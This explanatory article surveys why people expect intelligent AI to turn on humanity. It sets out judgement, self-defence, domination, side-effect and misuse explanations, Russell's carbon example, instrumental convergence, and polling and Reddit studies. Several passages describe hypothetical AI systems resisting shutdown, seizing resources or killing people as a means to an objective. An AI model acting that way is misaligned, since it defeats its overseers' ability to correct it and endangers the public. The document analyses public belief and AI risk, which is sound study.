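# Why people expect a smart AI to turn against humanity

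## What do people mean when they say AI would turn against humanity?

The idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would turn on the people who built it is familiar from films, newspaper comment pages and conversation. Many who hold it have no professional or specialist involvement in artificial intelligence (AI) or in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. In the everyday version, roughly, a machine clever enough to see the world clearly would blame humans for climate change, extinctions and wars, and conclude that the world would be better off without them.

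That short thought contains several claims: an intelligent machine would see the facts clearly, the facts count against humanity, the machine would care about this, and caring would lead it to act rather than complain or give advice. Listeners can follow the reasoning without having the steps spelled out because it draws on a folk theory, an everyday and mostly untaught set of beliefs that people use to explain and predict how something behaves. In *Socio‑cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021) distinguish folk psychology, which people apply to minds, from folk biology, which they apply to organisms, and folk physics, which they apply to lifeless objects. They argue that AI fits badly into this scheme because it looks like both an artefact and an agent. People class robots by appearance, variously as animals, tools, toys or children.

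Two people who agree that AI might end humanity can have different events in mind. For example, *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the opinions of podcast speakers into chains of reasoning. One chain leads from an uncontrolled, highly intelligent system to a catastrophe that allows no second attempt. Another leads from overuse of AI to dependence on machines, and then to people forgetting how to maintain a civilisation. Both count as existential danger, though no machine turns against anyone in the second.

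### One example, five explanations

The phrase "turn against humanity" can cover at least five explanations, which one example helps to separate. Suppose a government puts an AI in charge of cutting carbon emissions and gives it control over power stations, freight and farmland. Some months later, people begin to die in large numbers. Under each explanation, the same deaths happen for a different reason, and a different remedy seems obvious.

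In the everyday version of this idea, the AI judges humanity harmful or worthless and decides to remove it. It bases that judgement on emissions figures and the record of deforestation and war. If the judgement is the problem, the natural remedy is for people to earn a better one by cleaning up the atmosphere, treating animals and each other less badly, and perhaps showing the AI what is worth keeping.

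Now suppose that the AI has no opinion of humanity. It has closed the coal plants, a winter blackout has made it unpopular, and the ministry is preparing to shut it down, so it attacks first. This is the self-defence motive, in which an AI attacks humans because they could switch it off or compete with it. The remedies in this case resemble those between two parties who can hurt each other. The ministry might promise never to shut the system down, or it might build a switch that the system cannot reach.

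The AI in this version does not need to fear death, though people tend to imagine that it does. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a very capable machine would guard against being switched off because it could not achieve its objective, whatever that was, once it was off. In *But why would the AI kill us*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares adds that the machine could face competition, since people who have just built one extremely capable AI could build another. The new AI might threaten the first even if the people themselves could not.

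An AI with the domination motive wants power, freedom or revenge for its own sake. It uses the climate as a pretext, and keeps the power stations and freight network that the carbon programme hands it. People die because they resist, or because the AI resents its years of taking orders. The obvious remedy is not to build in such desires. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, has said that AIs will have no destructive emotions unless engineers build them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker describes the scenario as a projection of "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell quotes both men and replies that they misidentify the problem, since a machine might gather resources or resist shutdown merely as a step towards some other objective.

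That reply belongs to the side-effect account, the view that an AI could destroy humanity while pursuing some other goal, without ill will toward humans or any judgment of them. The emissions example is adapted from one Russell gave on BBC radio. In *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, Wells reports Russell's version, in which people ask a very intelligent climate-control system to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and the system works out that the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings. Russell says that even if the system were forbidden to kill, it could reach the same end more slowly by persuading people to have fewer children.

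The example shows why fixing the instruction, the obvious remedy, may take more than one extra rule. Such a rule blocks one way of pursuing the objective but leaves the objective unchanged. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) proposes a different design, in which the machine starts out uncertain about what people want and treats their choices and commands as evidence. Under suitable assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off, because their wish to do so is evidence about the goal it is meant to serve. This remedy addresses a badly specified objective, so someone who feared a vengeful machine would probably not think of it first.

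"Side effect" covers two different stories. In Russell's, the AI kills people as a means of cutting carbon emissions, because fewer people emit less. In Soares's, the deaths are closer to a by-product. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he describes very smart systems rearranging the world for their own odd purposes, "and we die as a side effect". An AI indifferent to humans has uses for the energy stored in living things and the energy of the sun, and people die because it consumes what they need. He compares this with the fall in the number of horses after the arrival of the car, which required no hatred of horses. Deaths would also be a by-product if a carbon-cutting AI covered the world's farmland with machinery for capturing carbon dioxide.

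Russell's story is the easier of the two to mistake for the everyday thought, because in both the machine concludes something like "humans are the problem". Russell's climate system reaches that conclusion by calculating where the carbon comes from, whereas a machine with the judgement motive reaches it by judging humanity morally. A listener who already expects the machine to condemn humanity could take the radio example as confirmation.

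If the AI in Russell's story had a cheap device that removed all the excess carbon from the air, it would no longer have a reason to remove people. A machine that had condemned humanity would still blame humanity for the wars and the lost species, and one that wanted power would still want it.

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool against other people, and it doesn't require the AI to disobey anyone. For example, an official might use the carbon system to cut off heating in districts that voted for the opposition. The remedies are those that societies already use against people, such as courts, elections, limits on access and criminal penalties. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which one AI expert, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, contrasted "evil AI destroying humanity" with the more pressing problem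 of "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

The explanations can also combine, with misuse leading to catastrophe as a side effect. Russell imagines a "Dr. Evil" who wants to take over the world, removes the safety features from a powerful AI and deploys a badly designed system that destroys the world instead. A good design would not have prevented this, because the villain chose not to use one, so Russell treats enforcement as a separate problem. He is not optimistic about enforcement, given how poorly the world has done against malicious software.

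### Terms from the specialist debate

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a machine as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot. News reports often use a lower threshold. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), for instance, applies the word to AI that exceeds humans at reasoning and problem-solving.

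Neither usage implies that the machine is conscious, has feelings or bears a grudge. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists the "evil" superintelligence among the myths about AI risk, and criticises the writer Michael Shermer for seeming to assume that a machine would have to be conscious or have emotions to be a threat. It also describes a standard warning in the AI safety literature against anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or motives to non-human things.

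The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17. The thesis is about which combinations are possible. Myers and Everett point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that it allows for a world in which more capable AI systems also happen to behave better, and some philosophers reject it altogether.

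Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and avoiding shutdown. An AI that cuts emissions and an AI that calculates digits of pi would both need electricity, and both would fail at their tasks if somebody turned them off. If this is right, a machine with no survival instinct might still act as if it had one, and its behaviour could look the same as that of a machine motivated by self-defence or domination.

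### What each kind of evidence can show

Finding out whether people worry about AI is easier than finding out which of these explanations they have in mind. Most figures in the news come from closed polls, in which a pollster reads out a statement about AI and offers a fixed set of answers. With a good sample, a closed poll measures how widespread a worry is, and repeated polls can track its growth. But a respondent who expects a machine to condemn humanity may give the same answer as one who fears a dictator with a fleet of drones.

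Closed polls about AI also prompt respondents by naming AI as a danger, which some may never have considered before. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to human survival, used an unprompted question instead, asking Americans and Dutch people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI, according to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Such answers show which dangers come to mind, but people who didn't mention AI may still take the risk seriously and have thought of others, such as nuclear war, first.

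To learn why people expect AI to turn against humanity, researchers ask them to explain in their own words, then sort the answers into themes. The sorting takes judgement, because an answer such as "it will realise that we are bad for the planet" could mean that the AI will condemn humans morally or that it will calculate, as in Russell's carbon example, that removing humans would reduce emissions. A coder who has only that line can't ask the respondent which they meant.

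Respondents may also be wrong about why they believe something. When asked for a reason, they may come up with an argument for a belief that came from somewhere else. Someone whose unease about AI began with a film they saw at twelve may answer a survey with an argument about climate change, and rebutting that argument would leave the unease in place. Open answers are still the most direct record of which reasons come readily to mind and seem worth giving.

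Online forums supply longer and less guarded text, but people choose to post there, and how much that choice matters depends on the forum. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed posts from two Reddit communities, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. Both are explicitly about harm and distress from AI, so their posts can show what such worries are like, but counting the worried posts would tell us almost nothing about the public. *What Does Reddit Actually Talk About When It Discusses AI Safety?*, a broader, exploratory sorting of posts from January to March 2026, also found threads about job losses, debates on European AI law and complaints about a chatbot's trustworthiness.

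Reader comments on news sites have the same weakness, and the method of counting can add another. In 2026 gabrielrecc, a member of the discussion site LessWrong, used an AI model to sort 199 reader comments on a guest essay by Soares in the *New York Times*. The model put only four under the theme that humanity would perhaps deserve an AI turning on it, and 16 under the theme that AI does not understand or want anything. But it gave each comment a single theme, so the four would not include a reader who mainly blamed corporate greed and added that humanity had it coming. A reader who thinks humanity deserves to go is also giving a personal judgement rather than predicting that a machine would judge the same way. In the replies to the post, another member reported "constantly" meeting the view elsewhere online that AI wants nothing, and a further reply cited from memory a statistic that about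 1% of users write 90% of comments.

Experiments are the best way to find out whether one belief produces another. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In one, 695 people in the United Kingdom read about either a man called Tom or a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI, described as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. They were told to suppose that the description was entirely correct, and then rated from one to seven how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected Tom or OmegaAI to be.

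Participants are randomly assigned to a version, so the groups should be alike in everything else, and a difference in their average ratings can be attributed to the text. No poll or forum study can support that kind of conclusion. But the experiment is artificial. OmegaAI does not exist, the participants came from a British online panel, and their ratings of how dangerous it seems don't show what they imagine it would do, or why.

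## How many people expect AI to threaten human survival?

In September 2026, clear majorities of Americans said in polls that AI might threaten human survival. Far fewer people think it probably will, and only about one in ten British adults mentions AI when asked an open question about the causes of human extinction.

The highest figure comes from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national survey of US adults that Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September 2026. It found that 73% of respondents were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

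The news outlet Politico had published a somewhat lower figure two weeks earlier. Its pollster, the London firm Public First, questioned 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% described the risk as significant and 26% as moderate. These add up to the 63% in Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a further 22% saw a very small risk or none.

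"Terrified" overstates what these people said. Many of the 63% chose "moderate", and someone can see a moderate risk without feeling much about it. Even those who chose "almost certain" may have meant either that AI will destroy humanity or only that it could.

That month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which includes harms much smaller than extinction. In a survey by the polling company YouGov for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI are "very serious" (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

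All of these polls followed alarming news. Landymore mentions a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. The Quinnipiac University Poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. Some of the concern may be a reaction to the headlines and could fade. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same warnings in September. By late October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* described worries that centred on privacy and trust. Half the British public used AI every week.

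### Misuse, or machines acting on their own?

The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, doing the harm themselves. Of those polled, 52% chose humans using AI and 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

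The 33% is not the share of Americans who think AI might attack people of its own accord, because respondents who worried about both dangers had to pick the larger one. The CBS News result suggests that many people do worry about both. The two Quinnipiac questions also differ in scope. The choice between humans and agents was about harm to humanity, which is broader than a threat to human survival, and respondents who said they were concerned about survival may have been thinking of a human attacker.

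Still, the comparison shows that misuse is the leading worry by a wide margin. This fits with other answers in the same poll, in which 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In open-ended interviews with UK residents, YouGov found that 32% raised misuse and online harms, such as fraud and deepfakes. A person who mainly distrusts the people in charge of AI has good reason to worry about its effect on human survival, even without expecting the AI itself to want anything.

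### How concern has changed

YouGov's British series, which goes back furthest, asks people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. In 2016, 5% chose robots or artificial intelligence, and in February 2022, 7% did. Fifteen months later, in 2023, the share rose to 17%, while no other cause on the list was chosen more often than before. YouGov (2023) reported these results shortly after senior figures in the field signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT had also become widely known by then.

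However, the share of Britons who thought an extinction event likely in their own lifetime stayed at around 10%. AI moved up the list of possible causes but remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). Demand for precautions changed more, with 64% wanting the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points from a year earlier and 37 points from 2016.

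In May 2023, YouGov found that 17% of Britons thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential when the subject came up, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported almost the same figures that autumn, 18% and 50%, even though Britain was hosting an international summit on AI safety that week and the newspapers were full of warnings.

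YouGov has repeatedly asked people in the United States how concerned they are that AI might end the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% of 1,989 adults by 20 November that year (YouGov, 2023). It fell further to 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults that ended on 3 December 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. It then rose to 37% in March 2025 and 43% at the end of June, when YouGov surveyed 1,112 adult citizens (YouGov, 2025).

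The fall from 46% to 36% is too large to put down to chance. The rise to 43% is less certain, because both surveys had margins of error, about four points in the June survey. But general attitudes to AI followed a similar path, improving for two years and then worsening in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). Public fear has not simply grown as AI has become more capable.

By September 2026, liberals had become more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

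One possible explanation is that Americans have come to see AI as one of President Trump's causes, because he has promoted it as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about existential risk. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a partisan reversal consistent with this. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest; by August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%. But if people were taking their view of extinction from party leaders, conservatives should have become less concerned, and they did not, so the explanation may apply only to liberals.

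The size of the political gap also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Landymore notes that the two groups were equally likely to call it "almost certain".

In April 2023, age made a larger difference than politics. YouGov found that 60% of American adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Concern was also higher among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often (63%) than among people who never did (37%), so unfamiliarity with the technology does not explain the fear well. Younger people may account for part of that difference, because they were more concerned about extinction of any kind. But frequent users were not just more anxious about everything, since they were about as concerned about nuclear weapons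 (70%) as non-users were (69%).

### Why the numbers differ so much

Some of the rise from YouGov's 43% in June 2025 to Quinnipiac's 73% within 15 months may be real, given the change among liberals, but a looser question had produced equally high figures three years earlier. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a short item from an American radio station. YouGov's stricter question about concern produced figures in the forties that same year.

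Survey questions that use words such as "could", "someday" and "potentially" are easy to agree with, because even a person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can truthfully say yes. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 US adults in October 2025. According to Android Central's summary, most of them answered that AI would surpass ordinary people's abilities and "maybe even one day destroy us all". Because of the "maybe", that majority could include people who think destruction is very unlikely.

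The best comparison of wordings comes from April 2023, when YouGov and Rethink Priorities both polled Americans, because opinion had little time to change between the surveys. YouGov set no time limit and found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults online and adjusted the results to match the US population. It estimated that 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. When it asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, only 4% picked AI.

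These figures could all be right. "Concerned" is the most ambiguous of the terms because, as Rethink Priorities points out, a respondent may be reporting how likely the event seems, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or a mixture. The YouGov survey shows that people do separate likelihood from concern, since 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. It also shows how little it takes for someone to tick "somewhat concerned". At the other end of the list, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race.

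Concern is also a reasonable response to a fairly small chance of a very bad outcome. In other research among Americans, Rethink Priorities found a median estimate of around 15% for the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100, though the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who gives a probability of 15% expects humanity to survive AI, but could still truthfully say they were very concerned.

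Rankings measure something different, because they count only the cause each person considers most likely. Somebody who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity, but nuclear war slightly more likely, is counted only under nuclear war. In the Rethink Priorities survey, nuclear war received 42% of the choices and climate change came second. This format can also produce misleading differences between groups. An estimated 6% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats, apparently in part because few Republicans chose climate change, which left more of them to choose other causes.

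Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". Unlike the questions above, this one didn't name AI as a possible danger. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, researchers checked the categories by hand, and the results were weighted to the adult population. An estimated 9% mentioned AI or robots, while 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, and 25% asteroids and other cosmic events.

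That is about half the 17% who had chosen AI from YouGov's British list the year before. The open question should, if anything, have produced a higher number, because nearly everyone gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. Climate change did score 20 points higher in the open survey. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the danger from AI plausible once somebody mentions it but not think of it unaided, or that they may think of it but fear looking silly if they bring it up themselves.

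The best-known polls on AI and extinction are American and British, so they are weak evidence of what people elsewhere think. One exception is the Existential Risk Observatory's open question, which Dutch respondents answered much as British ones did.

The following table sets the main wordings side by side. The dates and populations differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| What respondents said | Who and when | Share | Source |
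|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | US adults, September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | US adults, September 2026 | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | US adults, April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| At least somewhat likely that AI ends humanity, no time limit | US adult citizens, April 2023 | 44% | YouGov |
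| At least moderately likely within 50 years | US adults, April 2023 | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI among up to three likeliest causes, from a list | British adults, 2023 | 17% | YouGov |
| AI among three likeliest causes, unprompted | British adults, 2024 | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI the single likeliest cause, from a list | US adults, April 2023 | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

The order of the questions could also affect the answers, and YouGov's critics thought so in 2023. In its first April poll, of 20,810 adults, the company asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development before it asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race. The question about the pause quoted a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", so respondents had just read an alarming sentence before they were asked about extinction.

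YouGov ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after the one about extinction. It also listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, which 10% did. The result was again 46%.

This is reassuring about the original figure, but it doesn't prove that order has no effect, because YouGov changed several things at once and some of the effects may have cancelled out. Opening the second questionnaire by asking how likely humanity was to end at all could have made people more worried, while removing the warning could have made them less worried.

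The second poll did find that people were more concerned about extinction when a question named a cause. Before mentioning any particular danger, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 46% about AI doing so. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons is concerned about extinction. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than the broader event that contains it, because the specific event is easier to picture.

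YouGov got a similarly odd result in March 2026, when it asked about "a technology" ending the human race without naming one. It found that 41% were concerned, slightly fewer than the 43% who had been concerned about AI in particular nine months earlier, even though the broader question also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

### How much the concern weighs with people

Few people who see a danger seem to worry about it much from day to day. In a 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. An estimated 72% worried a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

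The pattern was the same three years later. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. According to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely.

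Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, after which opinion could move quickly. Some respondents may also not hold the belief very firmly. Rethink Priorities warns that AI is a complicated and probably unfamiliar topic for most people, and that surveys may pick up "pseudo-opinions", answers people give because they were asked. Both explanations could be true of different people, and a single closed question can't separate them.

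People support precautions when a pollster proposes them. In September 2026, 86% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Respondents can agree to a precaution without giving anything up, whereas naming AI as a top issue means leaving out the cost of living or health care.

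### What the polls leave out

Almost none of these pollsters asked why AI would endanger humanity. Even where a majority fears extinction, the polls give no estimate of how many people expect AI to form a hostile judgment of the human race. It could be most of the people who are concerned, or very few.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's question comes closest to measuring why people expect AI to turn against humanity, but it only distinguishes who would do the harm. The 33% who worried more about autonomous agents may include some who expect AI to condemn humanity and others who expect it to defend itself. Still others may have read that month's warnings about rogue agents and pictured a larger accident of the same kind. Open-ended questions about the causes of extinction don't help much either, because Rethink Priorities grouped all mentions of robots or AI together.

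The way pollsters describe AI may also lead some people to expect it to be hostile. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI to Americans as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A couple of months later, Rethink Priorities estimated the figure at 48%. Rethink Priorities had offered a finer range of answers, which may explain some of the difference, but it suggests that Monmouth's description could have made people imagine a hostile machine with aims of its own.

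In the same survey, an estimated 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would ultimately become more intelligent than people, but only 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. So at least 45% thought the first at least moderately likely but not the second. Some of them may expect extinction, or superhuman AI itself, to come later than that. But many people apparently don't think that a machine smarter than humans would soon wipe them out, and those who do must be relying on some further belief about what such a machine would want or do.

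## What reasons do people give in their own words?

The most detailed set of reasons about extinction from AI comes from people who downplay the danger. They were responding to a 2023 statement by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, then asked a new group of people for their reasons.

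Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes this second survey. The organisation recruited 1,101 US adults through the online panel Prolific and asked them to explain their view of the statement briefly. One researcher first sorted the comments from the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and another reviewed the sorting. A comment could count under more than one theme.

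| Reason for disagreeing with the statement | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will be under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

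The wording of the statement probably explains much of the top row. Respondents had just read a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and many objected to it. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad", but a person could believe that and still think AI is quite dangerous. Others named climate change as the more urgent problem, which may be why the theme was so much more common among younger respondents (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%). In the everyday story, AI turns against humanity because of what people have done to the climate, but the respondents who mentioned climate change gave it as a reason not to worry about AI.

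People who wrote that AI was not yet a threat seldom explained why a distant danger could wait. One recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. AI has become far more capable since these people wrote, so fewer people may give this reason today.

Two of the smaller themes show more about how people picture a machine. About 30 respondents wrote that AI would stay under human control, and most of them seemed to think that machines are controlled by people by nature. They argued that AI does only what people program it to do, or that it "will always rely on humans". A few trusted regulation, and one asked why nobody could just shut off the computer. About 17 thought AI was not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough to do harm. One of them doubted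 that AI would have a reason to take over, since AIs "don't experience actual emotion".

That respondent and a person who expects AI to hate or condemn humanity both assume that a machine would need feelings before it became a threat. They disagree about whether it has any. A doubter like this might change sides after talking to a chatbot that seemed to have feelings, without hearing an argument about extinction. When these respondents thought AI was harmless, they mostly thought it was weak or obedient. The idea that a highly intelligent machine would be too wise or too kind to harm people was not a recurring theme.

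Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse the comments of people who agreed with the statement. Its researchers found these comments less informative because many just repeated that AI was risky. The survey therefore gives no count of reasons for the group in which one would look for the judgement motive. The percentages for the doubters also describe only the 342 people in the sample, because the researchers did not weight them to match the US population.

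### Reasons from people who are worried

A much larger survey did analyse worried people's reasons, though it covered AI's risks to society in general. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) is based on a survey of 5,023 US adults from 9 to 15 June 2025. Its chapter *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports the main reasons written down by the 57% who rated the risks as high or very high.

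The most common reason, given by 27% of this group, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. A further 18% mentioned damage to accurate information, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses. None of these four themes is about what an AI might think of humans.

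Anyone who said they expect AI to turn against humanity is presumably in the control theme or among the answers that Pew Research Center does not describe. The control theme covers just under 10% of all adults, and not all of them were worried about AI turning on people. The chapter's example is a man in his sixties who thought society would be too slow to regulate a fast-moving technology, which is a complaint about governments. But Pew asked only for the main reason, so a teacher who expects AI to turn against humanity could still have written about her students.

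In April 2026, YouGov had an AI program interview 1,184 Americans, asking each up to 12 questions. The program first asked what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies, then adapted its questions to their answers. One in five raised what YouGov calls long-term existential risk. In YouGov's 1,263 parallel interviews in the UK, 26% raised "safety and catastrophic risk". In both countries, people who raised the subject mentioned it about six times on average.

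These shares are well above the 9% of British adults who named AI in 2024 when Rethink Priorities asked what might cause human extinction. But the YouGov conversations were about AI from the start, and the categories are broad. The American one covers AI escaping human control, its use as a weapon, shifts in power and large-scale harm to society. YouGov illustrates it with a comment from a man over 55 who thought AI would probably change society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined. He doesn't mention extinction or an AI's goals. A man in Scotland compared unsafe AI to a tsunami heading for his house, a danger that involves no hostility towards people.

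The interviewees had volunteered to chat with an AI, and some of the people who distrust the technology most may have declined. The opening question could also have influenced the answers, because someone who imagines speaking to a chief executive is likely to talk about what companies should do and may never mention what a machine would do.

Surveys that offer people a list of worries do not fill this gap. *What concerns people about AI?* (Travis M.) reports how 403 Americans rated 16 concerns in October 2025. The researchers compiled the list by searching the internet for worries about AI and adding ones they had heard themselves. The list includes superintelligence and handing over more and more control to AIs, but it has no separate entry for an AI that decides humanity is not worth keeping.

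The researchers might not have learned much even from such an entry. People who worried about one item tended to worry about the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings. A high score for superintelligence may reflect general unease about AI as much as a belief about what a superintelligence would do.

### What people write on forums

In the months after ChatGPT came out, consciousness and intelligence drew more comments on Reddit than any other AI topic. For *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 33,912 comments posted on 388 of the site's discussion boards between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. They used a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content, and labelled the main groups by hand. The largest of the 232 topics, "Consciousness and Intelligence of AI", had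 1,488 comments, just ahead of games and strategy with 1,424. Job automation had 581.

Machine consciousness, the largest topic, made up about 4% of the comments because the discussion was so scattered. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, since a fifth of it came from r/singularity, a board about runaway technological progress. People can also be interested in machine consciousness without predicting a revolt. In the example that Qi and colleagues print, a user tells someone else that self-aware AI does not exist yet and may not be possible. The topic made up a larger share of the negative comments than of the positive ones, but none of the ten biggest topics has a label that mentions extinction or a machine takeover.

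The exploratory sorting of Reddit posts mentioned earlier used a more direct search for talk about safety. The search used 40 terms, such as "AI safety" and "AI replace jobs", and found 7,178 posts from 29 January to 1 March 2026. Removing off-topic boards left 6,374 posts, which fell into 23 recognisable clusters, the largest with about a tenth of the posts. The most negative clusters were about things already happening to people, such as losing work to AI or dealing with machine-made spam. There were also debates about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, and about whether AI could be a person. The search terms probably missed many everyday versions of the fear, because people who think machines will get rid of us have no particular reason to use a term like "AI alignment".

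Only a minority of posts discussed extinction, even on boards about harm from AI. Zhu and colleagues used language models to assign each post from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction to one of 14 themes. The theme covering alignment, existential danger and AI acting on its own had 146 posts, or 12.3%, compared with 14.9% for addiction and dependency. Its share was presumably higher on r/AIDangers alone, since the other board is about compulsive chatbot use. The counts add up to 1,185 posts, although the researchers collected 2,428, and the difference is unexplained.

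The posts describe quite different fears. One user was "genuinely terrified" after following experts on AI risk, and panicked about dying young. Another reasoned that if a chatbot's instinct was to catalogue a user's weaknesses, a more powerful system might "use people instead of helping them". Someone else feared that an AI rewarded for human approval might find ways to alter the humans.

The last of these is close to an argument that specialists make, and the first user had clearly been listening to specialists. Forum posts are an imperfect record of folk theory because some of the people writing them have picked up expert ideas, perhaps only in part, and combined them with what they already believed.

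Shorter reactions often contain no argument. In October 2018 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas leaping over obstacles. An anthropologist who studies anxiety about AI found fear, jokes and reminders of Skynet, the computer network that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films, in the responses on Twitter. One person wrote that somebody should kill the robot now.

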